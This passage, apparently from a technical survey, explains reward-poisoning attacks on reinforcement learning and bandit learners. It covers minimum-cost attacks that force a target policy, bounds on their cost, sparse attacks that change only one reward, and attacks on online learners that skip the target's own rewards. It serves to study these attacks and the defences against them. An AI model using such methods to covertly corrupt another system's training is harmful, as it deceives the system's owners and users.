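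Both bounds depend on how much a change in the rewards can change the Q-values, and vice versa. If no Q-value changes by more than $d$, then no reward changes by more than $(1+\gamma)d$, because the Bellman equation makes each reward the difference between a Q-value, which changes by at most $d$, and a discounted future value, which changes by at most $\gamma d$. Conversely, if no reward changes by more than $c$, then no Q-value changes by more than $c(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = c/(1-\gamma)$.

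For the upper bound, the attacker raises the Q-values of all the target's actions by $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$ and lowers all the others by the same amount. This closes the largest shortfall and all smaller ones. None of the $T$ rewards then needs to change by more than $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\Delta(\varepsilon)$.

The lower bound comes from the state with the largest shortfall. The difference between two Q-values there must change by $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, so at least one of them must move by at least half that amount. Some state-action pair's average reward must therefore change by at least $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\Delta(\varepsilon)$. An equal-shift attack changes every record for that pair by this much, and the pair has at least $n_{\min}$ records. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* extends this argument to agents that maximise average reward.

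For a fixed $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ and a finished data set of size $T$, the upper bound grows in proportion to $T$ under $\ell_1$ and to $\sqrt T$ under $\ell_2$, and it doesn't grow under $\ell_\infty$. If the data set contains $k$ copies of every record, the true minimum and the bounds all grow by a factor of exactly $k^{1/\alpha}$. But if the extra records all belong to a few common pairs, the lower bound doesn't change, and the true minimum may hardly rise.

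An attacker can compute $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ from the clean data and use it to estimate in advance how much the rewards must change. The estimate will often be very rough, because the upper bound is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the lower one even without the counts. This ratio is 19 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

### The two-state example in full

The paper's smallest experiment uses the example with states A and B, where the reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The data set has one record for each of the four state-action pairs. The target policy is always to move, with a margin of 1. Ma and colleagues minimised the $\ell_2$ norm of the change in rewards. The minimum was 2, reached by the swapped rewards described earlier. When they ran the learner on the poisoned data, its Q-values converged to a point exactly on the edge of the permitted region.

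A short calculation, which is not in their paper, confirms this cost and gives the minimum for the other norms. With $m$ again standing for the rewards for moving and $k$ for the rewards for staying, the conditions for always moving by a margin of 1 are

$$0.53\,m_A + 0.47\,m_B \ge k_A + 1, \qquad 0.47\,m_A + 0.53\,m_B \ge k_B + 1.$$

Adding them gives $m_A + m_B - k_A - k_B \ge 2$. In the clean data the left-hand side is −2, so the four changes must contribute at least 4, and the $\ell_1$ cost is at least 4. If four numbers add up to 4, the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1, so the $\ell_2$ cost is at least 2. The largest of the four is at least 1, so the $\ell_\infty$ cost is at least 1. Swapping the rewards achieves all three minimums.

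Many attacks achieve the minimum $\ell_1$ norm of 4. The attacker could raise both rewards for moving by 2 and leave the rewards for staying unchanged, or lower both rewards for staying by 2 and leave the rewards for moving unchanged. The explicit attack from the feasibility proof, which sets the rewards to 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying, also has an $\ell_1$ norm of exactly 4, but its $\ell_2$ norm is 2.69 and its $\ell_\infty$ norm is 1.9.

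Here $\Delta(1) = 10 - 9 + 1 = 2$, so the general bounds place the $\ell_2$ cost between $\tfrac12\times0.1\times2 = 0.1$ and $\tfrac12\times1.9\times2\times\sqrt4 = 3.8$. The true value is 2, which is not close to either bound. The construction behind the upper bound finds the best attack in this case, by raising the Q-values for moving from 9 to 10 and lowering those for staying from 10 to 9. The upper bound is too high because it allows for a change in future values, whereas the best Q-value in each state is 10 both before and after the attack.

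$\Delta(\varepsilon)$ also depends only on the worst state, so it can't distinguish a target that differs from the best policy in one state from a target that differs in all of them. Suppose that the attacker wants the agent to move from A but stay in B. The largest shortfall is still 2 and the $\ell_2$ bounds are still 0.1 and 3.8. The only condition that now fails in the clean data is

$$0.1\,m_A + 0.9\,k_B - k_A \ge 1,$$

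whose left-hand side is −0.1. The cheapest $\ell_2$ attack lowers the reward for staying in A by 0.60, raises the reward for staying in B by 0.54 and raises the reward for moving from A by 0.06. It costs only 0.82, against 2 for the target of always moving. Much of the change goes to B, where the target sends the agent, because a better destination makes the move from A more attractive.

Ma and colleagues compare their attack with reward shaping on the same four records. They use the optimal value as the potential, which is 10 in both states, so shaping subtracts 1 from every reward.

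| Data | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Stay |
| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Stay |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Move |

After shaping, the learner still chooses to stay, but it finds the right Q-values in one round of calculation because the best value in each state is now 0, which is its starting guess. Shaping and poisoning both change all four rewards by 1, so the changes have the same size in every norm. They differ only in direction, since shaping lowers both rewards in each state while poisoning lowers one and raises the other.

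### Uneven data

Real data sets seldom contain every action equally often. Suppose the records come from an agent that usually stays, so each state has nine records of staying and one of moving. This variation isn't in the paper by Ma and colleagues, but it follows directly from the cost formula with counts. The averages are the same as before, and the four shifts must still contribute 4 in total. Shifting the reward for staying now involves nine records.

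| Norm minimised | Change to each record of moving | Change to each record of staying | Least cost | Cost of the original swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | +2 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| $\ell_2$ | +1.8 | −0.2 | 2.68 | 4.47 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Under $\ell_1$, there is now only one optimal attack. A unit of effect adds 1 to the norm through moving and 9 through staying, so the attacker changes only the rewards for moving and leaves 18 of the 20 records untouched. Under $\ell_2$, the attacker still spreads the change, because a small shift in a common pair adds very little to a sum of squares. The optimal shifts are inversely proportional to the counts, so they are 1.8 and 0.2, and the norm is $\sqrt{2\times1.8^2 + 18\times0.2^2} \approx 2.68$. Under $\ell_\infty$, only the largest change counts, so the attacker alters all 20 records.

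With still more records of staying, the $\ell_1$ cost remains 4 and the $\ell_2$ cost never exceeds $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$, while the upper bounds keep growing with $T$. The growth rates that Ma and colleagues derive are therefore only upper bounds, and the actual cost can be far lower when the target's actions are rare in the data. This may be common, because a competent agent rarely takes the actions an attacker wants to teach.

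### Grid worlds and sparse attacks

The larger experiments use two mazes, each with one record for every state-action pair and a margin of 0.1. In the first, the goal has a reward of 2. Most steps have a reward of −1, but stepping onto a grey cell has a reward of −10. The best policy takes a long route around the grey cells, but the attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route that crosses two of them. The second maze has two goals, with rewards of 1 and 2, and every step has a reward of −1. The attacker wants the agent to go to the goal with the higher reward, which is too far away for that reward to justify the extra steps. For cells off the attacker's chosen route, the target policy keeps the action that was originally best.

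The attack succeeded in both mazes. Ma and colleagues minimised $\ell_2$ in the main experiments and $\ell_1$ in an appendix.

| Maze | $\ell_2$ cost | $\ell_2$ norm of original rewards | $\ell_1$ cost | $\ell_1$ norm of original rewards | Rewards changed by the $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 105 | 1 |
| Two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 121 | 12 of 124 |

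In the first maze, the $\ell_2$ attack changes 16 rewards. The poster by Ma and colleagues shows that the attack lowers the rewards along the old route by 0.572 at the start, then 0.515, 0.464 and so on down to 0.200. Each reduction is about 0.9 times the one before, which matches a discount factor of 0.9. Later rewards have less influence on the decision at the start, and an $\ell_2$ attacker does best by changing each reward in proportion to its influence.

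The largest change is at the goal, where one reward rises by 2.139. This accounts for about two thirds of the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the changes, and the $\ell_1$ attack changes only this reward. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there forever, choosing among four actions that do nothing and originally give a reward of 0. The target action there is "go up", so the attacker has to raise its reward by at least 0.1 to break the tie. The $\ell_1$ attacker raises it by 3.27. The agent then receives 3.27 at every step after reaching the goal, which is worth about 33 on arrival at a discount factor of 0.9. Each step of delay reduces that value by a tenth, so the agent crosses the grey cells to get there sooner.

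This one-reward attack depends on the episode continuing after the agent reaches the goal, so that the attacker can offer an endless stream of reward for actions taken there. The second maze is a more typical example of a sparse attack, with about a tenth of the rewards changed.

Boyd and Vandenberghe note that minimising an $\ell_1$ norm tends to produce sparse solutions. The two-state target of moving from A and staying in B shows why. The attacker has to add 1.1 to the left-hand side of the failing condition. A unit change in the reward for staying in A contributes 1, compared with 0.9 for staying in B and 0.1 for moving from A. Each unit of change adds the same amount to the $\ell_1$ norm, so the attacker changes only the reward for staying in A, by 1.1. The $\ell_2$ attack changes all three rewards because several small changes give a smaller $\ell_2$ norm than one large one. The $\ell_\infty$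 attack also changes all three, by 0.55 each. Minimising $\ell_1$ does not always favour the sparser attack, however. When the target is always moving, changing two rewards by 2 and changing four by 1 give the same $\ell_1$ norm.

### How small is a small attack?

Ma and colleagues call their attacks small because the costs are low compared with the norm of the original rewards, about 12% and 3% for the two $\ell_2$ attacks. The reviewer who found feasibility obvious also objected to this comparison. Adding the same large number to every reward doesn't change the policy, but it makes any attack look tiny. In the two-state example, the rewards have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.41 and the attack costs 2, or 141% of the norm. If every reward were 100 higher, the same attack would work at the same cost, which would be only 1% of the norm.

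The reviewer suggested subtracting the mean reward before taking the norm, which gives 200% in both cases. This solves the problem of the constant, but a single large change can still look negligible when the comparison includes hundreds of rewards the attacker never needed to touch, which the reviewer also raised as a problem. The one-reward attack on the first maze comes to about 3% of the $\ell_1$ norm, but it changes a reward from 0 to 3.27 in a state where the other three actions still give 0.

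Whether anyone would notice an attack depends on what the defender checks. Ma's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (2021), distinguishes between keeping each change small, so that no record looks like an outlier, and interfering rarely. The first aim suggests the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The second suggests $\ell_0$, and $\ell_1$ is a convenient convex substitute for it.

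Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the largest change and the total change together. They argue that an extreme reward makes a record suspicious, while too many slightly odd records make the whole data set look unreliable. The two limits pull against each other. In the uneven two-state data, suppose that the attacker may change no record by more than $c$, where $c$ lies between 1 and 2. The cheapest attack raises each record of moving by the full $c$ and lowers each record of staying by $2-c$, for a total change of

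$$2c + 18(2-c) = 36 - 16c.$$

The total is 4 when $c = 2$, 12 when $c = 1.5$ and 20 when $c = 1$. When $c$ is below 1, no attack can achieve the margin. Minimising the total with a limit on each change is still a linear program, so it can be solved efficiently.

### Learners that allow for uncertainty

The meta-reviewer of the paper by Ma and colleagues praised the extension from simpler decision problems without states, but described the results as limited to batch learning and simple algorithms and "far from real applications". Another reviewer found the test problems very small. Besides the two-state example and the mazes, the only experiment was on a linear-quadratic controller steering a simulated vehicle.

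Xu and colleagues add a more specific objection. The attack assumes a learner that finds the best policy for the estimated MDP, regardless of how well the data cover that policy. Recent algorithms for learning from fixed data are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid behaviour the data do not cover well. Such a learner may not adopt a target policy even when the poisoned rewards make it look best. This is a serious difficulty for the smallest attacks, which change the rewards of rare actions. In the uneven two-state data, the $\ell_1$ attack relies on a single record of moving from each state, and a pessimistic learner could reasonably give those two records little weight.

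Wu and colleagues show how to attack learners that place a confidence interval around each estimated reward and transition probability. The interval's width typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of records of the action, so an action with one record has an interval three times as wide as an action with nine. The attacker doesn't know exactly how the learners use these intervals, so it makes the target policy win in every environment that is plausible given the poisoned data. In a problem with a single time step, the lowest plausible reward for the target's action must exceed the highest plausible reward for any alternative by the margin. Rare actions therefore require larger changes, which partly offsets the advantage of having few records to edit.

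If the size of the attack is measured with the $\ell_1$ norm, the basic version of this problem is again a linear program, even with several agents. Wu and colleagues also show that attacking the agents one at a time can change rewards more than necessary. In their example, two agents each choose between two actions, and the first action always earns an agent 1 more than the second, whatever the other agent does. The attacker therefore doesn't need to change any rewards to make both agents choose the first action. But an agent's reward also depends on its partner's choice, ranging from 1 to 3 for the first action and from 0 to 2 for the second. An attacker who ignored the partner's choices would see that these ranges overlap and change rewards unnecessarily to separate them.

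## Poisoning a planning agent: margins, neighbour policies and cost bounds, 2020 to 2021

A planning agent works from the MDP itself, so the number of times a state-action pair appears in a data set no longer matters. Rakhsha and colleagues compare policies by their overall score, which depends on how often a policy visits each state, whereas Ma and colleagues compared Q-values state by state.

The 2020 conference paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, covered agents that maximise average reward and attackers who change either the rewards or the transitions. The 2021 journal version added agents that maximise discounted reward and attackers who change rewards and transitions together.

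### A margin in overall score

The score of a policy is its average reward, weighted by occupancy:

$$\rho^\pi = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\, r(s,\pi(s)).$$

This is the expected discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$ or, when $\gamma = 1$, the average reward per step, which suits tasks with no natural end, such as managing an inventory. The attack succeeds if the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by the margin:

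$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger} \ge \rho^{\pi} + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \neq \pi^\dagger.$$

The theory assumes that the MDP is ergodic, which here means that every policy has a positive occupancy in every state. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A and always stays there never reaches B, so its choice of action in B has no effect on its score. Two policies that both stay in A and differ only in B therefore tie under any rewards, and no attack can give either of them a margin. A little randomness in the transitions removes the problem. The Q-value margin of Ma and colleagues doesn't need this assumption because it compares the actions in every state, whether or not the agent reaches it.

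### From the score gap to the Q-value gap

As written, the attacker's condition requires one inequality for each rival policy, which makes $|A|^{|S|} - 1$ inequalities, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,023 rivals. Ng and Russell's inequalities avoid listing every rival when the target policy only has to be optimal, but they do not cover a margin in score. To enforce a margin, the attacker needs a formula that relates scores to Q-values.

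Let $\pi$ be the target and $\pi'$ any rival. The Bellman equation for taking the rival's action once and then following the target can be rearranged as

$$r(x,\pi'(x)) = Q^\pi(x,\pi'(x)) - \gamma\sum_y P(y\mid x,\pi'(x))\,V^\pi(y).$$

Now average both sides over the states, using the rival's occupancy as weights. The left-hand side becomes the rival's score. The last term simplifies because occupancy obeys a balance equation, in which the share of time spent in $y$ comes partly from starting there and partly from arriving from other states:

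$$\mu^{\pi'}(y) = (1-\gamma)\,d(y) + \gamma\sum_x \mu^{\pi'}(x)\,P(y\mid x,\pi'(x)),$$

where $d(y)$ is the probability of starting in $y$. Substituting this, and using the fact that $(1-\gamma)\sum_y d(y)V^\pi(y)$ is the target's score, gives

$$\rho^\pi - \rho^{\pi'} = \sum_x \mu^{\pi'}(x)\,\big[V^\pi(x) - Q^\pi(x,\pi'(x))\big].$$

The same formula holds for average reward if each reward in the Q-values is measured relative to the policy's average reward. Rakhsha and colleagues take the formula from earlier work by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour.

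A neighbour policy, written $\pi\{s;a\}$, takes action $a$ in state $s$ and agrees with the target everywhere else. For such a rival, every term of the sum except the one for $s$ is zero:

$$\rho^\pi - \rho^{\pi\{s;a\}} = \mu^{\pi\{s;a\}}(s)\,\big[V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The score gap is therefore the Q-value gap multiplied by the neighbour's occupancy of the state where the two policies differ. In the two-state example with swapped rewards, an agent that always moves scores 1. If both policies start in A, the neighbour that stays in B earns 1 for its first move and nothing afterwards, so it scores 0.1. It spends 0.9 of its discounted time in B, where the Q-value gap is 1. The formula therefore gives a score gap of 0.9, which equals 1 − 0.1.

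This identity implies that the attack needs larger reward changes in rarely visited states. For the target's score to exceed a neighbour's by $\varepsilon$, the Q-value gap must be $\varepsilon/\mu^{\pi\{s;a\}}(s)$. With a margin of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 is enough if the neighbour spends half its time in $s$, but the gap must be 10 if it spends 1% of its time there. In the second case, the neighbour departs from the target on only one step in a hundred, so each departure must lose a hundred times the margin. Lowering the reward for $a$ in $s$ lowers $Q^\pi(s,a)$ by the same amount, so if the Q-values start out equal, an attacker who changes only this reward must lower it by 10.

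For average reward, the occupancy of a state is one divided by the average number of steps between visits. If the target policy needs 99 steps on average to get back to $s$ after action $a$, the neighbour policy that takes $a$ in $s$ returns every 100 steps on average, so its occupancy of $s$ is 1%. Securing a score margin therefore requires the largest reward changes for actions after which the target policy takes longest to return to $s$.

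### Why checking the neighbours is enough

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target beats every other deterministic policy by $\varepsilon$ exactly when it beats each of its neighbours by $\varepsilon$. There are only $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, so the 1,023 comparisons for 10 states and 2 actions reduce to 10. One direction is obvious, since the neighbours are themselves rivals. The other takes four steps:

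1. Suppose that the target beats every neighbour by $\varepsilon$. By the identity, its action has a higher Q-value than every alternative in every state. The general formula then gives every rival a lower score, so the target is the only best policy.
2. Take a rival that differs from the target in several states. The target has the higher score, so in at least one of those states the target's action is better than the rival's own, even for an agent that follows the rival afterwards.
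3. Replace the rival's action in that state with the target's. The score does not fall, and the new policy differs from the target in one state fewer.
4. Repeat until only one difference remains. The result is a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original rival. Since the target beats this neighbour by $\varepsilon$, it beats the original rival by at least $\varepsilon$.

The occupancies depend on the transitions and not on the rewards, so an attacker who changes only the rewards can compute them once and treat them as constants. Each comparison with a neighbour policy is then a linear inequality in the rewards, and finding the smallest attack is again a convex program. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same lemma for discounted scores.

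The shortcut is less useful when the attacker can't set the rewards directly. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker can influence the agent only by changing how a second agent behaves. The lemma does not directly apply there, and deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard.

### Bounds on the cost of changing rewards

For each alternative action, the attacker can compute from the original MDP how far the target falls short:

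$$\chi_\varepsilon(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \rho^{\pi^\dagger} + \varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right]_+ \quad \text{for } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s),$$

with $\chi_\varepsilon(s,a) = 0$ for the target's own actions. By the identity, the fraction equals the amount by which $Q(s,a)$ exceeds the Q-value of the target's action, plus $\varepsilon$ divided by the occupancy. It is therefore the change in the Q-value gap that the attack has to bring about. All the Q-values here belong to an agent that follows the target, whereas the shortfall $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ of Ma and colleagues uses those of the best policy.

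The bounds also depend on how well connected the MDP is. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs:

$$\alpha = \min_{s,a,s',a'}\ \sum_x \min\big(P(x\mid s,a),\,P(x\mid s',a')\big).$$

$\alpha$ is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current state or action, and 0 if two state-action pairs have no possible next state in common, as in the original two-state example.

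For average reward, the cheapest attack $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\chi_\varepsilon\|_\infty \ \le\ \|\hat r - \bar r\|_p \ \le\ \|\chi_\varepsilon\|_p,$$

where $p$ is the chosen norm. The upper bound comes from an explicit attack that always works. It lowers the reward for each alternative action by $\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)$ and leaves the target's own rewards alone.

The lower bound adapts the batch argument, with the overlap between next states in place of the discount factor. If no reward changes by more than $c$, the difference between two actions' immediate rewards changes by at most $2c$. The actions may also lead to different states, where later rewards have changed by different amounts. But their next-state probabilities overlap by at least $\alpha$, so at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of any such difference carries over from each step to the one before. In total, the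 Q-value gap changes by at most

$$2c\,\big[1 + (1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)^2 + \cdots\big] = \frac{2c}{\alpha}.$$

The attack must change the worst gap by $\|\chi_\varepsilon\|_\infty$, so $c$ is at least $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\chi_\varepsilon\|_\infty$. With discounting, at most a fraction $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ carries over, so the factor in the lower bound becomes $(1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha)/2$. When $\alpha = 0$, this is $(1-\gamma)/2$, the same factor as in the batch problem.

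This lower bound is sharper than the one in the journal version's main theorem. That theorem also covers changes to the transitions, and its bound uses $\chi_0$, the shortfall without a margin. If the target is already the best policy but leads by less than $\varepsilon$, $\chi_0$ is zero and the general bound gives no information, while the 2020 bound for reward-only attacks is positive whenever $\alpha$ is positive.

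Adding randomness to the two-state example shows how far apart the bounds can lie. With probability 0.9 the action works as intended, and with probability 0.1 the next state is A or B at random. Staying still earns 1 and moving earns 0. The agent maximises average reward, and the attacker wants it to always move, with a score margin of 0.1. The target policy scores 0, while each neighbour scores 0.95 and spends 0.95 of its time in the state where it stays still. Both shortfalls are therefore $(0.95 + 0.1)/0.95 \approx 1.105$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The true minimums in the table follow from adding the two neighbour conditions, as in the batch example.

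| Norm | Lower bound | True minimum | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.055 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.055 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.055 | 0.55 | 1.11 |

The upper bound equals the true cost under $\ell_1$ but is twice the true cost under $\ell_\infty$. This is because the optimal $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the rewards for staying and raises those for moving by 0.55 each, while the attack that gives the bound changes only the rewards for staying. The lower bound is one tenth of the true cost under $\ell_\infty$ and one fortieth under $\ell_1$.

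In general, the upper bound can be up to $\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\,[|S|(|A|-1)]^{1/p}$ times the lower one. Under $\ell_\infty$ this factor is $2/\alpha$, however many states there are. Under $\ell_1$ it also grows with the number of alternative actions whose shortfalls the attacker has to close. If $\alpha = 0$ and the agent maximises average reward, the lower bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

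### Changing the transitions instead

Some attackers can't alter rewards, for instance because the agent computes its own reward from its current state. They may still be able to alter what happens after each action. In inventory management, supply and demand determine these transitions, and an attacker might find them easier to interfere with than the rewards. The attacker makes an action less attractive by making it lead more often to low-value states.

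An attack that changes only the transitions may be impossible. If all rewards are equal, every policy has the same score whatever the transitions are. The attack also fails if the rewards differ by less than the required margin. Attacks that change only the rewards do not have this problem.

Changing transitions also makes the problem harder to solve. The occupancies then depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the constraints contain products of unknowns and the program is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues also require each transition probability to stay at or above a fraction $\delta$ of its original value, which keeps the MDP ergodic.

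A joint attack changes both rewards and transitions, at a cost for each state-action pair of

$$C_r\,|\hat r(s,a) - \bar r(s,a)| + C_p\sum_{s'}|\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - \bar P(s'\mid s,a)|.$$

The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ determine how much changes to rewards and transitions add to the attack's cost. Rakhsha and colleagues used $C_r = 3$ and $C_p = 1$ in their experiments. With these weights, changing an action's reward at a cost of 1 lowers its Q-value by 1/3. Changing its transitions at the same cost moves a probability of 1/2 from one state to another, because the cost counts both the decrease for one state and the increase for the other. This lowers the Q-value by $\gamma/2$ times the difference in value between the two states. With $\gamma$ close to 1, changing the transitions therefore lowers the Q-value more for the same cost when the states differ in value by more than about 2/3.

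Their upper bound for joint attacks uses this comparison. The attacker first shifts probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one for as long as this costs less than lowering the reward, then lowers the reward to close the rest of the gap. Because the attacker can always use just one of the two methods, the minimum cost of a joint attack is never higher than that of either single attack, given the same per-unit costs.

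### The chain and navigation experiments

Rakhsha and colleagues tested these attacks on two small MDPs, a chain and a navigation task. The chain has four states and two actions, left and right. Its reward depends only on the state. It is 0.5 in two states, −0.5 in a third, and in the fourth a value the experimenters varied between −5 and 5. The target policy is to go right in every state. The navigation task has nine states and also two actions in each. In both MDPs, an action works as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. The main offline experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

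Every attack that could change rewards succeeded at every margin tested, from 0 to 1, although the attack cost rose with the margin. On the chain, the transition-only attack became infeasible at margins above 0.75; in the 2020 experiments with average reward, the limit was 0.85. Joint attacks could have a much lower attack cost than attacks on rewards or transitions alone. With a reward of −2.5 in the fourth state and a margin of 0.1, the joint attack on the chain had a cost of 0.831. Under the cost weights used, this equals the cost of changing rewards by only 0.28 per state-action pair.

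The general bounds for this joint attack were 0.006 and 9.851, which differ by a factor of more than 1,500. In the journal version, the cost for average reward is 0.823, with bounds of 0.006 and 13.730. That lower bound looks too high, because the experiments set $\delta$ to 0.0001 and the theorem's lower bound for average reward on this chain can't exceed $\delta$. The gap between the bounds is therefore probably wider than reported.

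The measured costs of the joint and transition-only attacks are only upper bounds on the true minimums, which Rakhsha and colleagues had no efficient way to find. For the joint attack, they blended the original MDP with the solutions to the reward-only and transition-only problems in various proportions. From each blend, they solved an easier convex problem in which the rewards and transitions for the target policy's actions stay fixed, then kept the lowest-cost result. Their run times on chains of different lengths (in seconds, averaged over five runs) show that this takes much longer than solving the reward-only program once.

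| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 14.98 | 126.97 |
| Joint | 8.35 | 42.45 | 273.20 |
| Joint, target's own actions unchanged | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.27 |

At 100 states, the full joint attack took about 450 times as long as the reward-only attack. The times are still modest, and the attacker can shorten them by trying fewer blends, at the risk of finding an attack that makes larger changes to the MDP. The larger obstacle is that all these programs need a separate entry for every state-action pair and complete knowledge of the original MDP. Rakhsha and colleagues left large and continuous environments to future work.

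The last row of the table shows that the joint problem becomes easy when the attacker does not modify the target's own actions, because it splits into a separate small problem for each alternative action. Under this restriction, attacks on the planning agent required considerably larger changes in both environments, since the attacker could no longer make the target itself more attractive.

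## Poisoning an online learner: leaving the target's rewards unchanged, 2018 to 2021

An attacker alters a planning agent's rewards once, but the changes made to an online learner's rewards add up for as long as training lasts. Researchers first showed that this total can stay small in the simplest environment, which has a single state.

### Bandits

A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with one state. In each round, the learner chooses one of $K$ actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm's average reward is fixed but unknown to the learner. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose news articles and advertisements, with clicks as rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees the chosen arm and its reward, then alters the reward before the learner receives it. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target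 arm in all but a vanishing fraction of $T$ rounds. The attacker also wants the total size of the changes to grow more slowly than $T$.

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's average reward $\bar r_i$, including the target arm's, $\bar r_\dagger$. It never touches the target arm. Whenever the learner pulls another arm $i$, the attacker subtracts

$$\big[\bar r_i - \bar r_\dagger + \varepsilon\big]_+.$$

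Every other arm's mean reward is now at least $\varepsilon$ below the target's. The regret of good bandit algorithms grows like $\log T$, so they pull each inferior arm only about $\log T$ times. The attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, so the total change also grows like $\log T$. Increasing $T$ from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles $\log T$.

If the attacker instead raised the target arm's reward until it beat the others, the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to $T$. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time.

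In practice the attacker is unlikely to know the averages. Jun and colleagues designed attacks that don't require this knowledge for two popular algorithms. The first algorithm, $\varepsilon$-greedy, usually pulls the arm with the best recorded average and occasionally explores by picking one at random. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's recorded average below the target's by a safety gap. The gap is twice the statistical uncertainty in the target's average, so later low rewards from the target are unlikely to drop its average below the others. The learner then pulls other arms only when it explores. If the exploration rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, this happens about $\log T$ times.

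The second algorithm, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average that is larger for arms it has rarely tried. Against UCB, the attacker pushes the averages of the other arms down by an additional amount $\Delta_0$. If $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, the learner pulls each non-target arm at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times, with high probability. A larger $\Delta_0$ costs more per pull but leads to fewer pulls. An attacker who knows $T$ in advance can choose $\Delta_0$ so that the total cost grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$.

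In simulations with two arms, the $\varepsilon$-greedy learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. The UCB learner pulled the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it. Most of the total reward reduction against UCB came near the beginning, when a few large reductions made the better arm look so poor that the learner did not pull it again for a long time.

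These results assume that the attacker knows the noise level and can lower rewards without limit. Jun and colleagues note that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. If the reward is a click, worth 0 or 1, a reward of −3 would be easy to spot.

The attacker also has to know which algorithm the learner uses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) removed this requirement. Its attacker records the true rewards and uses them to estimate how much each arm's average reward exceeds the target's. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts this estimated difference plus the uncertainty in both averages. The total change to the rewards is $O(\log T)$ against any learner whose regret is $O(\log T)$ with high probability. In the paper's simulations, this total was slightly larger than for the specialised attack on $\varepsilon$-greedy and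 much larger than for the one on UCB.

One weakness of the proof is that it relies on a regret guarantee for arms with fixed average rewards, but the attack makes those averages drift because the amount subtracted changes as the attacker's estimates improve. Some bandit algorithms have guarantees even when rewards change arbitrarily over time. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can force a target arm on any no-regret algorithm of this kind with a total change to the rewards that grows sublinearly over time, and gives a matching lower bound for attackers who don't know the algorithm. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2024) keeps the success criterion of Jun and colleagues, which is close to the definition of "attackable" that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later used for MDPs.

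Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm is immune to such attacks, but their conclusion depends on the attacker seeing the learner's choice first. Lykouris and colleagues had proposed a robust algorithm for a setting in which the attacker must fix its changes to all the arms before the learner picks one. They counted the largest change in each round toward the attack's total, whichever arm the learner picked. In this setting, even rounds in which the learner pulls the target add to the total, because the attacker must still prepare a reduction for the other arms.

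### Paying at every step

With several states, an attacker could solve the planning problem from the previous section and give an online learner the resulting rewards. The learner would adopt the target policy, but the cheapest solution to the planning problem often changes the rewards for the target's own actions. Once the learner complies, it collects those rewards all the time. The attacker's average cost per step then tends to

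$$\sum_s \mu^{\pi^\dagger}(s)\,\big|\hat r(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - \bar r(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big|,$$

where $\hat r$ is the poisoned reward. This is positive if the attack changes any target reward in a state the agent keeps visiting, and the total cost then grows in proportion to training time.

The one-reward attack on Ma and colleagues' first maze is an extreme case, because against an online learner the attacker would have to change the reward by 3.27 at every step after the agent reached the goal.

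*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* avoids this expense with one more constraint:

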